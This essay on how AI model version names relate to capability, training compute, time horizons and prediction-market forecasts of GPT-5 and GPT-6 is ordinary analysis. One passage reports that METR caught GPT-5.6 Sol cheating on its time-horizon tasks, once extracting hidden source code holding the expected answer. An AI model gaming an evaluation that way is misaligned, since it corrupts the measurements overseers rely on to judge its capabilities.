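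The forecast "Fable 5.2 will be able to break into a well-defended company network" is false if the model has the skill but the safeguards work. The same forecast about Mythos would then be true, even though the trained parameters are the same. Someone who took the two names for two levels of capability would credit Anthropic with two advances when it had made one.

The name a forecaster should use depends on the question. A bank that wants to know what criminals could do with a public chatbot next month should ask about Fable and how well its safeguards hold. Someone who wants to know how far AI capability has come should ask about the underlying model, whose abilities Mythos probably shows more fully. The right name for a rule also depends on what the rule is for. The US export-control directive that suspended the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 listed both names.

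### Orion and Spud

OpenAI has twice given a half number to a model that many outsiders expected to get a whole number. The evidence about what the company intended is uneven.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had meant Orion to be GPT-5, and Epoch AI later came to the same view. In his February 2025 post, Altman wrote that OpenAI would next release GPT-4.5, "the model we called Orion internally", but he didn't say whether the company had ever planned another name for it.

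In the same post, Altman described GPT-5 as a system that would combine OpenAI's GPT models with its reasoning models, reason for longer when a task required it, and use all the company's tools. If the Journal was right, the meaning of "GPT-5" had changed between December and February from a single very large model to a combination of models. A forecast from 2024 that GPT-5 would be much larger than GPT-4 could have been a good forecast about Orion and a poor one about the product OpenAI eventually sold as GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

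Someone asked Altman when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would come out, and he answered "weeks / months". GPT-4.5 arrived 15 days later and GPT-5 after almost six months. His timing was fairly accurate, but he had already decided which model would get which name. Outsiders making the same forecast a few months earlier could not have known that.

OpenAI finished training a model codenamed "Spud" in about March 2026. In an interview on 2 April, Brockman called it "a new base" and "a new pre-train", and said it contained perhaps two years' worth of research. He meant that OpenAI had pre-trained a model from scratch, which suggested a new whole number under the old naming convention. Many people expect a point release to be closer to an existing model with more post-training.

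Many people outside the company therefore expected Spud to be GPT-6, and traders on prediction markets put prices on a GPT-6 release. In March, Altman had said that OpenAI was training what he thought would be "the best model in the world hopefully by a lot". Some observers took this to be GPT-6, but he gave no version number and may have meant Spud or a later model. OpenAI released Spud on 23 April as GPT-5.5.

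The expectation rested on a reasonable inference from Brockman's description and on a naming convention that OpenAI had never promised to keep. People who believed a substantially new model was coming were right about the technology, but the forecast "OpenAI will release GPT-6 by May" would have been wrong.

OpenAI again described a model before settling on its number, calling Astra "our next major model" on 1 August 2026. This time it later chose a whole number.

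### How OpenAI decides when to raise the number

Altman has been fairly open about how loosely OpenAI chooses version numbers. On a podcast in June 2025, about two months before GPT-5 came out, former OpenAI employee Andrew Mayne asked him whether he would be able to tell GPT-5 from a really good GPT-4.5. "Not necessarily," Altman replied. He said OpenAI could keep improving 4.5, or "at some point you could call it five", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"*.

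Altman also said the question had become harder. OpenAI used to train and release a big model, then a bigger one. Now it can keep post-training a model after release, so there is no obvious point at which one product ends and the next begins. He mentioned an internal debate about whether to "turn up the big number on new models" or keep releasing updates under the same name, as it had with GPT-4o.

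Altman's answer is decent evidence that OpenAI had no fixed threshold for a new version number. If it had one, he could have said so without revealing whether any model had passed it. He may still have been holding back, since a chief executive has good reasons not to describe a product before its launch. The Decoder found him noncommittal and thought OpenAI was trying to manage the hype around GPT-5.

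This leaves room for commercial motives, since a new whole number attracts attention that a point release can't easily match. At the briefing for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told journalists that the model probably marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that Brockman ended with "Welcome to the AGI era".

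The number may also help to sell a more expensive product. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, compared with $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A launch-day assessment by Artificial Analysis, preserved in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, found large gains in programming but similar performance to Sol on the Intelligence Index. Six days later, Astra was 6 points ahead on the index's harder version 4.3. Customers deciding whether to pay two and a half times as much per token had the name and launch presentation immediately, but had to wait for independent tests to give a clearer picture. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI chose the name for this reason, but it would have been an ordinary marketing decision.

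There are also good reasons to hold a number back. OpenAI can launch "GPT-6" only once, and if the model disappoints, it can't give the name to a better one a few months later. A weak launch does more damage when people expect more from a whole number. By June 2025, The Decoder was describing GPT-5 as a release that could show whether the industry "thrives or collapses". People expect less from a half number. When OpenAI launched Orion as GPT-4.5, it could present the model as a further step in pre-training and keep the name GPT-5 for something it hoped would impress people more.

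## How much capability has changed from one version to the next

A company that chooses its version numbers loosely can still end up with steps of similar size if it saves each new number for a model that seems about as far ahead as the last one did. OpenAI's steps from GPT-3 through GPT-6 were unequal, and which one looks largest depends on whether one compares training compute, benchmark scores, the length of task the models complete, or the months between releases.

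### Training compute

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵, and its median estimate for GPT-5 is about 5 × 10²⁵.

| Step | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase | Months | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 3 × 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁵ | 67-fold | 34 | 4.4-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5-fold | 29 | 1.5-fold |

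Training compute rose 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (2023), but only 2.5-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (2025). Under OpenAI's old convention of a hundredfold increase per whole number, GPT-4 would be version 3.9, GPT-4.5 (at roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP) would be 4.4, and GPT-5 would be 4.1. To stay on the trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer, or about 20 times what Epoch AI estimates it used.

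OpenAI has not published GPT-5's compute, and informed outsiders have described it differently. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, counted it among several training runs "much bigger than GPT-4", which suggests a larger increase than the factor of 2.5 implied by Epoch AI's median estimate. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise figure. Even if GPT-5 took four times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, it would only match GPT-4.5, and the step from GPT-4 would be tenfold, compared with 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

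More importantly, these figures leave out experiments, which also use a great deal of OpenAI's computing. Its spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. Developers can also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

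### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's explanation begins with how little developers used to spend on post-training. In its hypothetical example, OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. From about September 2024, when researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training.

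Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In the example, the bill falls from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold figure is rough because Epoch AI had limited data and the saving varies by benchmark, but even a much smaller saving would have made post-training the obvious place to spend more money.

That explains why a smaller model beat GPT-4.5 at tasks such as coding and search, but not why OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the same post-training, which might have produced something better than either model. Epoch AI thinks the company had too little time. Post-training takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial is slower and more expensive on a larger model. It also requires high-quality practice material, which people have to design and collect.

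Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as "a big disaster". A smaller model is also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this saving mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used its outputs to train a small one.

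This is an outsider's reconstruction, but other companies' models fit it. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but they didn't necessarily produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used much more compute than GPT-4 but didn't clearly outperform its rivals. The whole field had found a cheaper way to improve its models, so the small increase in compute for GPT-5 was not a sign that OpenAI had fallen behind.

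### What is known about GPT-6's compute

In September 2025 Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training would soon account for a large share of training compute. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any large increase after that would also greatly increase the total. OpenAI was also about to bring far more chips online.

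The forecast looks right, although OpenAI has not published a FLOP figure for GPT-6 Astra. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes Astra as OpenAI's largest training project so far. It also reports that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told journalists before the launch that the company had pre-trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas.

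If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about what an Nvidia H100 manages in a large training run, a hundred thousand of them perform 4 × 10¹⁹. Epoch AI assumes that large training runs last two to nine months, which would put Astra's training compute at roughly 2 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is level with GPT-4.5. If the chips were two and a half times as fast as an H100, the high end would be about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

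Training compute probably grew between 4-fold and 50-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-6. This range is wide, but all of it lies above the 2.5-fold step to GPT-5 and below the 67-fold step to GPT-4. Under the old numbering convention, Astra would still not have reached version 5.

A GPT-6 that followed the convention would have taken as much compute to train as 10,000 GPT-4s. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated how quickly the largest data centre of December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training. At 20 runs a month, that data centre would need about 40 years to train such a GPT-6. Lee expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to complete over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, and even there the training would take almost four years. GPT-5 used 2.5 times GPT-4's compute, which the December 2025 data centre could have supplied in less than four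 days.

### Benchmark scores

Two of the most widely used benchmarks when GPT-4 came out were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU and GPT-4 about 86%. On HumanEval, GPT-3 solved almost none of the problems and GPT-4 solved 67%.

These are enormous gains, and GPT-5 could not have repeated them. A perfect MMLU score would be only 14 points above GPT-4's, a third of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. Models released before GPT-5 had already closed most of the remaining gap to 100%, with o3 scoring 93% on MMLU and the smaller o4-mini scoring 99% on HumanEval. A plot of the two benchmarks by version number therefore shows a huge rise followed by a small one. The second rise is small because scores cannot exceed 100%, so it is little evidence of how capable GPT-5 is.

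The size of an improvement depends on whether we count correct answers or mistakes. On HumanEval, GPT-4 failed a third as many problems as GPT-3, a threefold improvement. The failure rate then fell from 33% to 1% with o4-mini, a 33-fold improvement. The later gain is about half the size of the earlier one in percentage points, but more than ten times as large when measured by the reduction in failures. Both ways of counting are valid, though a person who depends on the program working may well care more about failures.

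Epoch AI tried to get around the ceiling by using different benchmarks for the two steps. For each step, it chose tests that were widely cited at the time and hard for the older model. For GPT-5, these included GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and two sets of competition mathematics problems. It found dramatic improvements at both steps. If anything, it understated the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because it had no results on these tests for the original GPT-4. It instead used versions from June 2023 and April 2024, the second of which was a substantial update.

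The comparison is good evidence against the view that GPT-5 barely improved on GPT-4, but much weaker evidence that the two steps were equal. Choosing tests that are hard for the older model leaves the newer one plenty of room to improve, so a large gain would be likely even if progress had slowed somewhat. A ten-point gain can also represent different amounts of improvement on different tests. Epoch AI calls its own method naive and says there is no single objective measure of long-term progress. It notes that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%, though both count as five points.

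### Time horizons per version and per month

Time horizons have no such ceiling in principle, because researchers can always look for a longer task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August 2025, METR's published estimates were 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

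From these figures one can calculate progress per version and progress per month. GPT-4's horizon of 300 seconds is 33 times GPT-3's 9 seconds. The number of doublings in a 33-fold increase is log₂ 33, or about 5.1. Dividing 34 months by 5.1 gives one doubling every 6.7 months. The table repeats the calculation for the later steps:

| Step | Time horizon | Increase | Months | Doublings | Months per doubling |
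|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 33-fold | 34 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5 minutes to 2 h 17 min | 27-fold | 29 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 2 h 17 min to about 40 hours | about 18-fold | 13 | 4.1 | about 3 |

Progress appears to be slowing down when measured by version, since the increase falls from 33-fold to 27-fold to 18-fold. The same data show it speeding up when measured by month, because OpenAI shortened the interval between whole-number versions.

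Assuming that each new version brings a similar improvement can lead to large forecasting errors. Suppose that in August 2025 someone expected GPT-6 to improve on GPT-5 by as much as GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4, after an equally long wait. They would have predicted a horizon of about 63 hours in January 2028. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September 2026 with a horizon of about 40 hours, so they would have overestimated the model and far underestimated progress over the next year. Extending the 6.1-month doubling trend instead would have predicted 40 hours in about September 2027. That is also late, but by one year, and it requires no guess about version names.

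The difference between doubling times of 6.7 and 6.1 months is not reliable. Epoch AI, using slightly different estimates, gives increases of 36-fold and 25-fold, which work out at 6.6 and 6.2 months. Across METR's uncertainty range for GPT-5, 1 to 4.5 hours, the doubling time could be from 5 to 8 months. The case for an acceleration by 2025 rests on the many models in between. ryan_greenblatt estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

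The figure for GPT-6 Astra is rough. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the best models' horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The table uses 40 hours for a work week. If Astra's true horizon were 30 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be 3.5 months, and if it were 60 hours, the doubling time would be 2.8 months. Either is about half the doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

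METR has also never tested all four models on the same tasks. When it introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it did not re-test models from before 2023 (METR, 2026). It reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still cites 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks. According to Faisal, the November update added much longer tasks. The 18-fold increase therefore compares results from different sets of tasks.

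A more basic problem is that equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a task that takes people 30 minutes is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Above and below that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model's time horizon can therefore increase from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold changes.

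This matters a great deal for GPT-5. On its way from 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, the horizon had to cross most of the easy stretch. As a crude correction, one can treat everything between 2 and 30 minutes as free and count only the doublings outside it:

| Step | All doublings | Doublings outside 2–30 minutes | Months per counted doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 9 |
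| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 13 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 4.1 | 4.1 | about 3 |

After the correction, GPT-6 has the largest step of the three and GPT-5 clearly the smallest. The rate per month falls between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then rises sharply. The correction is too large, because the easy stretch is not completely flat. It also assumes that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate up to 40 hours. But it is enough to change the ranking, and with it applied, progress no longer speeds up between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though it still does between GPT-5 and GPT-6.

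Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that even this faster pace carries over to ordinary work. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026, a period that includes the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Some of the gap is expected, since METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. The slow growth is harder to dismiss, although the data cover only four months at one company. If Naam is right, the step to GPT-6 was much smaller for people who use AI at work than the 18-fold increase suggests.

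### Progress between whole numbers

Much of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 reached users before GPT-5 was released. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5 with its estimate of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. The horizon grew 18-fold from GPT-4 to o3, then by half from o3 to GPT-5. Measured in doublings, nearly 90% of the growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had already happened by April 2025, with the release of o3, a model from a different series. At an 80% success rate, the gain from o3 to GPT-5 was smaller, from 20 minutes to 25.

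METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model OpenAI released in November 2025, was an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5. A forecaster who waited for GPT-6 before looking for progress would have missed this improvement.

We can't tell from time horizons how much of the step to GPT-6 had already happened by GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended so heavily on how the testers treated these attempts that METR (2026) did not consider it reliable.

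Benchmarks give a mixed answer about what changed when the number went from 5.6 to 6. These results come from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026):

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 40% | 59% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 60% | 69% |
| GDP.pdf (reasoning over professional documents) | 27% | 31% |
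| DeepSWE (programming) | 72% | 68% |
| Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience (lower is better) | 92% | 51% |

The hallucination rate is the share of cases in which a model that doesn't know the answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting it. Halving it is a big improvement for anyone who relies on the answers. However, Astra did slightly worse than Sol on DeepSWE. It also scored about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations and uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by who beats whom. A 45-point deficit means Astra's work would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol's. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took 24 turns per task on this test and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work.

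Some of the improvement was in speed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A chart of scores alone would show the 7-point gain but not the drop in time.

A single score averages over differences between subjects. Epoch AI's capability index rates GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematician and a programmer could therefore reasonably disagree about whether GPT-6 deserved a new whole version number.

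The way testers run a benchmark can also affect a score more than a change of version does. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments that they have to work out for themselves. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same score with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. This 37-point difference is almost twice Astra's lead over Sol on Terminal-Bench.

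Point releases by other companies have also brought large improvements. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted how long the best model's time horizon would be by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then led at about 5 hours, and Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and measured about 12 hours. That is a 2.4-fold increase for a 0.1 increase in version number, compared with a 1.5-fold increase from o3 to GPT-5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the increase could have been tiny or much larger. Even so, by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative, as explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Because the forecast was in hours, Cotra could reassess it within weeks.

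OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis reported that Sol matched Astra's overall score on its index at about 15% of the cost per task. For work like the tasks in the index, a company spending $100,000 a month on Astra could have switched to Sol and got similar quality for about $15,000.

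## Forecasting-platform questions and the record of release predictions

Version numbers should work best in forecasts of release dates, where the size of a version step doesn't matter, and forecasting platforms have a long public record of such forecasts. Metaculus opened its main question on GPT-5 on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. By the time the question resolved on 7 August 2025, 1,229 people had made forecasts. For most of that period they expected GPT-5 too early, and a much smaller group later expected GPT-6 too late. The size of these errors depended partly on which models OpenAI chose to call GPT-5 and GPT-6.

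### How authors write and settle a question

A forecasting question has a title, some background, a deadline or range of dates, and resolution criteria. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. On Manifold they trade with play money, and on Polymarket with real money. A "Yes" share on Polymarket pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 78 cents implies a probability of about 78%.

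Someone then has to compare what happened with the criteria. On Metaculus, staff do this, and on Manifold, the question's author usually does. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a deposit, and if others dispute it, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote. A question about GPT-5's release is easy to settle when OpenAI releases a product with that name, but harder when the company releases something important under another name.

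Many question writers include a successor clause, which also counts a differently named model if people recognise it as the next generation. These clauses vary a lot, as four questions show.

In 2023 the forecasting platform INFER, now the RAND Forecasting Initiative, ran a question on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public that year. The criteria for *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* allowed the model to have another name, but it had to be a true successor to GPT-4 "as opposed to an update (e.g., GPT-4.5)".

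Manifold's question "By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5" was about a particular model, because Altman had said he wasn't sure OpenAI would use the name. A model released under another name counted only if OpenAI made clear that it was the one people had been expecting.

In the forecaster Matthew Barnett's Manifold question *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st*, a model counted, regardless of its technology, if OpenAI's staff consistently called it "GPT-6" and at least some customers could use it.

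Under the rules of Polymarket's market on GPT-6, a recognised successor to GPT-5 counted, but anything labelled GPT-5.5 did not. The rules, reproduced in Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*, illustrated "successor" with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Spud is a good test for these rules because many outsiders expected it to be GPT-6, but OpenAI sold it as GPT-5.5. Two of the four questions were about GPT-5, so the table moves their rules up one generation.

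| Question | What counts | Spud, sold as GPT-5.5 | The same model, sold as GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFER | GPT-6, or a successor to GPT-5 that is more than an update | Probably No | Yes |
| Manifold, "expected to be called" | The model people expected to be GPT-6, if OpenAI confirms it | No, without that confirmation | Yes |
| Barnett | Whatever OpenAI's staff call GPT-6 | No | Yes |
| Polymarket | GPT-6 or a recognised successor, but nothing like GPT-5.5 | No | Yes |

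INFER's rule gives the least certain answer. Brockman's description of Spud as a new base model supports calling it a successor, but the rule uses a half number as its example of an update, and a judge would probably follow the example. Manifold's rule is the only one under which Spud could clearly have counted despite its name, if Altman had said it was the model people had been calling GPT-6. That makes the rule better at following the technology, but it also lets OpenAI decide the outcome by making a statement.

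Successor clauses are most useful if a company drops its numbering. Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* had a provision that applied if OpenAI's next flagship broke with the GPT-N pattern and there was clearly no GPT-5 to come. As long as the numbering continues, the exclusions mostly determine which models count. GPT-5.5 would not have qualified under Polymarket's rules however good it was, even though their comparison with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 sounds like a standard for how much better a model must be.

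Polymarket also had a market on GPT-5.5, with the opposite exclusion. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, GPT-5.6 or GPT-5.7 would have counted as well, but a new flagship called GPT-6 would not. The 432 traders in the market traded about $365,000. OpenAI called Spud GPT-5.5, so people who had bet that GPT-5.5 would be out by the end of June 2026 won. If OpenAI had released the same model on the same day but called it GPT-6, people who had bet on GPT-6 would have won instead.

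Once OpenAI sold each version in several tiers, question writers had to exclude even more. Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026), which opened the day after GPT-6 Astra's launch, required both "Astra" in the name and a number of 6.1 or higher. It ruled out new snapshots of GPT-6 Astra, successors to Sol, Terra and Luna, and specialised models for programming, images and speech. The exclusions mattered in October, when OpenAI called off GPT-6.1 Astra and launched only GPT-6.1 Sol, which didn't count. OpenAI then released a qualifying model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The market's opening prices, 29% for a release by the end of October and 74% by the end of the year, fit this timing well, but only $1 had been traded, so they are weak evidence of what a crowd believed.

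### The record on GPT-5

People who heard in 2023 that GPT-5 would come out that year had some reason to believe it. OpenAI applied for a trademark on the name in July, and in November Altman told the Financial Times that the company was working on the model.

Forecasters on the platforms mostly didn't expect GPT-5 in 2023. One later review of market prices found that the odds of a release or announcement that year never went above 13%, and were between 2% and 7% in the last three months. INFER's final crowd forecast was 2%. The platforms' forecasts were much more accurate than the rumours, perhaps because their users looked at the gap of almost three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

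Forecasters then became too optimistic about 2024. In January of that year, a market gave a 76% chance of GPT-5 by December. An undated forecast on the Metaculus question *When will GPT5 be announced?* had a median of 25 August 2024 and a quartile range from mid-May 2024 to 10 February 2025. The forecast must have been made before mid-May 2024, because it put a quarter of its probability before then. OpenAI announced GPT-5 almost six months after the end of the quartile range.

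Later medians moved steadily back:

| Time of forecast | Platform | Median date for GPT-5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Prediction markets | September 2024 | 11 months early |
| May 2024 | Prediction markets | December 2024 | 8 months early |
| September 2024 | Manifold | February 2025 | 6 months early |
| April 2025 | Manifold | Early August 2025 | A few days |
| July 2025 | Manifold | Mid-August 2025 | About a week late |
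| Last before resolution | Metaculus | 14 August 2025 | A week late |

The Manifold medians come from prices for successive months. In September 2024, prices implied a 43% chance that GPT-5 would be released before February 2025 and a 62% chance before March, so the median fell in February. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* listed 46% before August and 70% before September, which puts the median in the first week of August.

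For most of 2024, GPT-5 always seemed to be five to eight months away. Press reports encouraged this impression. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* quotes a report in which an unnamed chief executive who had seen "a version of GPT-5" called it "materially better". OpenAI didn't release anything called GPT-5 until a year after that summer, so the version the executive saw was probably not the model it eventually sold as GPT-5.

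The forecasts of late 2024 look much more accurate as forecasts of Orion's release than of GPT-5's. Manifold's median forecast in September was February 2025, and OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on the 27th of that month. If OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5, as the Wall Street Journal reported, traders had a good idea of when the next very large model would arrive and were wrong by six months because the company changed its name. Under the market's rules, GPT-4.5 could not count as GPT-5, because two weeks before the launch Altman had described GPT-5 as a separate product that would come later.

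That post also helps explain why forecasts improved so much in 2025, because Altman had said publicly what GPT-5 would be and that it was weeks or months away. On 27 February, with GPT-4.5 just out, Metaculus opened a simpler question, *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025). It attracted 393 forecasters and resolved Yes in August.

The last median on the original Metaculus question was only a week late, and its quartile range ran from 30 July to 12 September. A separate Metaculus question on public availability, *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), was closer, with a median of 12 August from 113 forecasters. But by July the press widely expected an August launch, which made the right week much easier to predict than it had been the previous year.

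Metaculus's baseline score measures the crowd's forecasts over the whole time a question is open, including the early ones. Spreading probability evenly over the possible dates earns zero, and a nearly perfect forecast would earn well over 100. H559's question scored 7.0, and the one on public availability scored 11.6. Over the whole period, the crowd did only slightly better than someone who had no idea when GPT-5 would come out.

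### Predicting GPT-5 from its number

Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about the hardware behind AI training, tried to date GPT-5 from the naming convention. His argument from early 2025 goes roughly as follows:

1. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each whole number has meant a hundredfold increase, so GPT-5 should take about 2 × 10²⁷.
2. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can train a model of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is enough for a GPT-4.5 but not a GPT-5.
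3. OpenAI's new Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, might host 200,000 or more newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100. That would be enough.
4. These chips start to ship in bulk in early 2025. Allowing for installation, four months of pre-training and one month of post-training, the model would be ready in about November.

The arithmetic in the third step holds up. Two hundred thousand of the newer chips equal 500,000 H100s. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and four months is about 10⁷ seconds, the total is

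5 × 10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Nesov concluded that GPT-5 should come out in late 2025 at the earliest, provided OpenAI kept to its usual naming. One person thought OpenAI had no real naming convention and would have called Orion GPT-5 if the model had been good enough. Another read Altman's February post as a plan to put the GPT-5 label on "a glorified wrapper" around existing models. Nesov replied that a wrapper could still contain a model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and raised the possibility of an announcement in December 2025 and a release the following February. He also accepted that OpenAI might break its naming pattern.

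The naming pattern did break. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about three months before Nesov's earliest date, and by Epoch AI's estimate its training used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fortieth of what he had inferred from the name. The objectors understood OpenAI's naming better. But there is no sign that Nesov was wrong about the hardware, since nothing suggests OpenAI had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by that August. The closest match to the model he described may be GPT-6 Astra, whose training compute could be as high as about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

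His forecast would have been more useful without the name GPT-5. He could have predicted that OpenAI couldn't train a model of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP before November 2025. That prediction follows from steps 2 to 4 alone, and OpenAI's decision to sell a smaller model as GPT-5 wouldn't have affected it.

### The record on GPT-6

Two weeks after GPT-5 came out, the Metaculus user exmateriae opened a question on GPT-6. Three snapshots from that autumn show the following forecasts:

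| Snapshot | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | 15 | 11 November 2026 | 6 May 2027 | 29 January 2028 |
| October 2025 | 16 | 26 September 2026 | 9 March 2027 | 15 December 2027 |
| November 2025 | 17 | 27 October 2026 | 27 May 2027 | 16 November 2027 |

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, before the lower quartile of all three forecasts. The medians were six to nine months too late.

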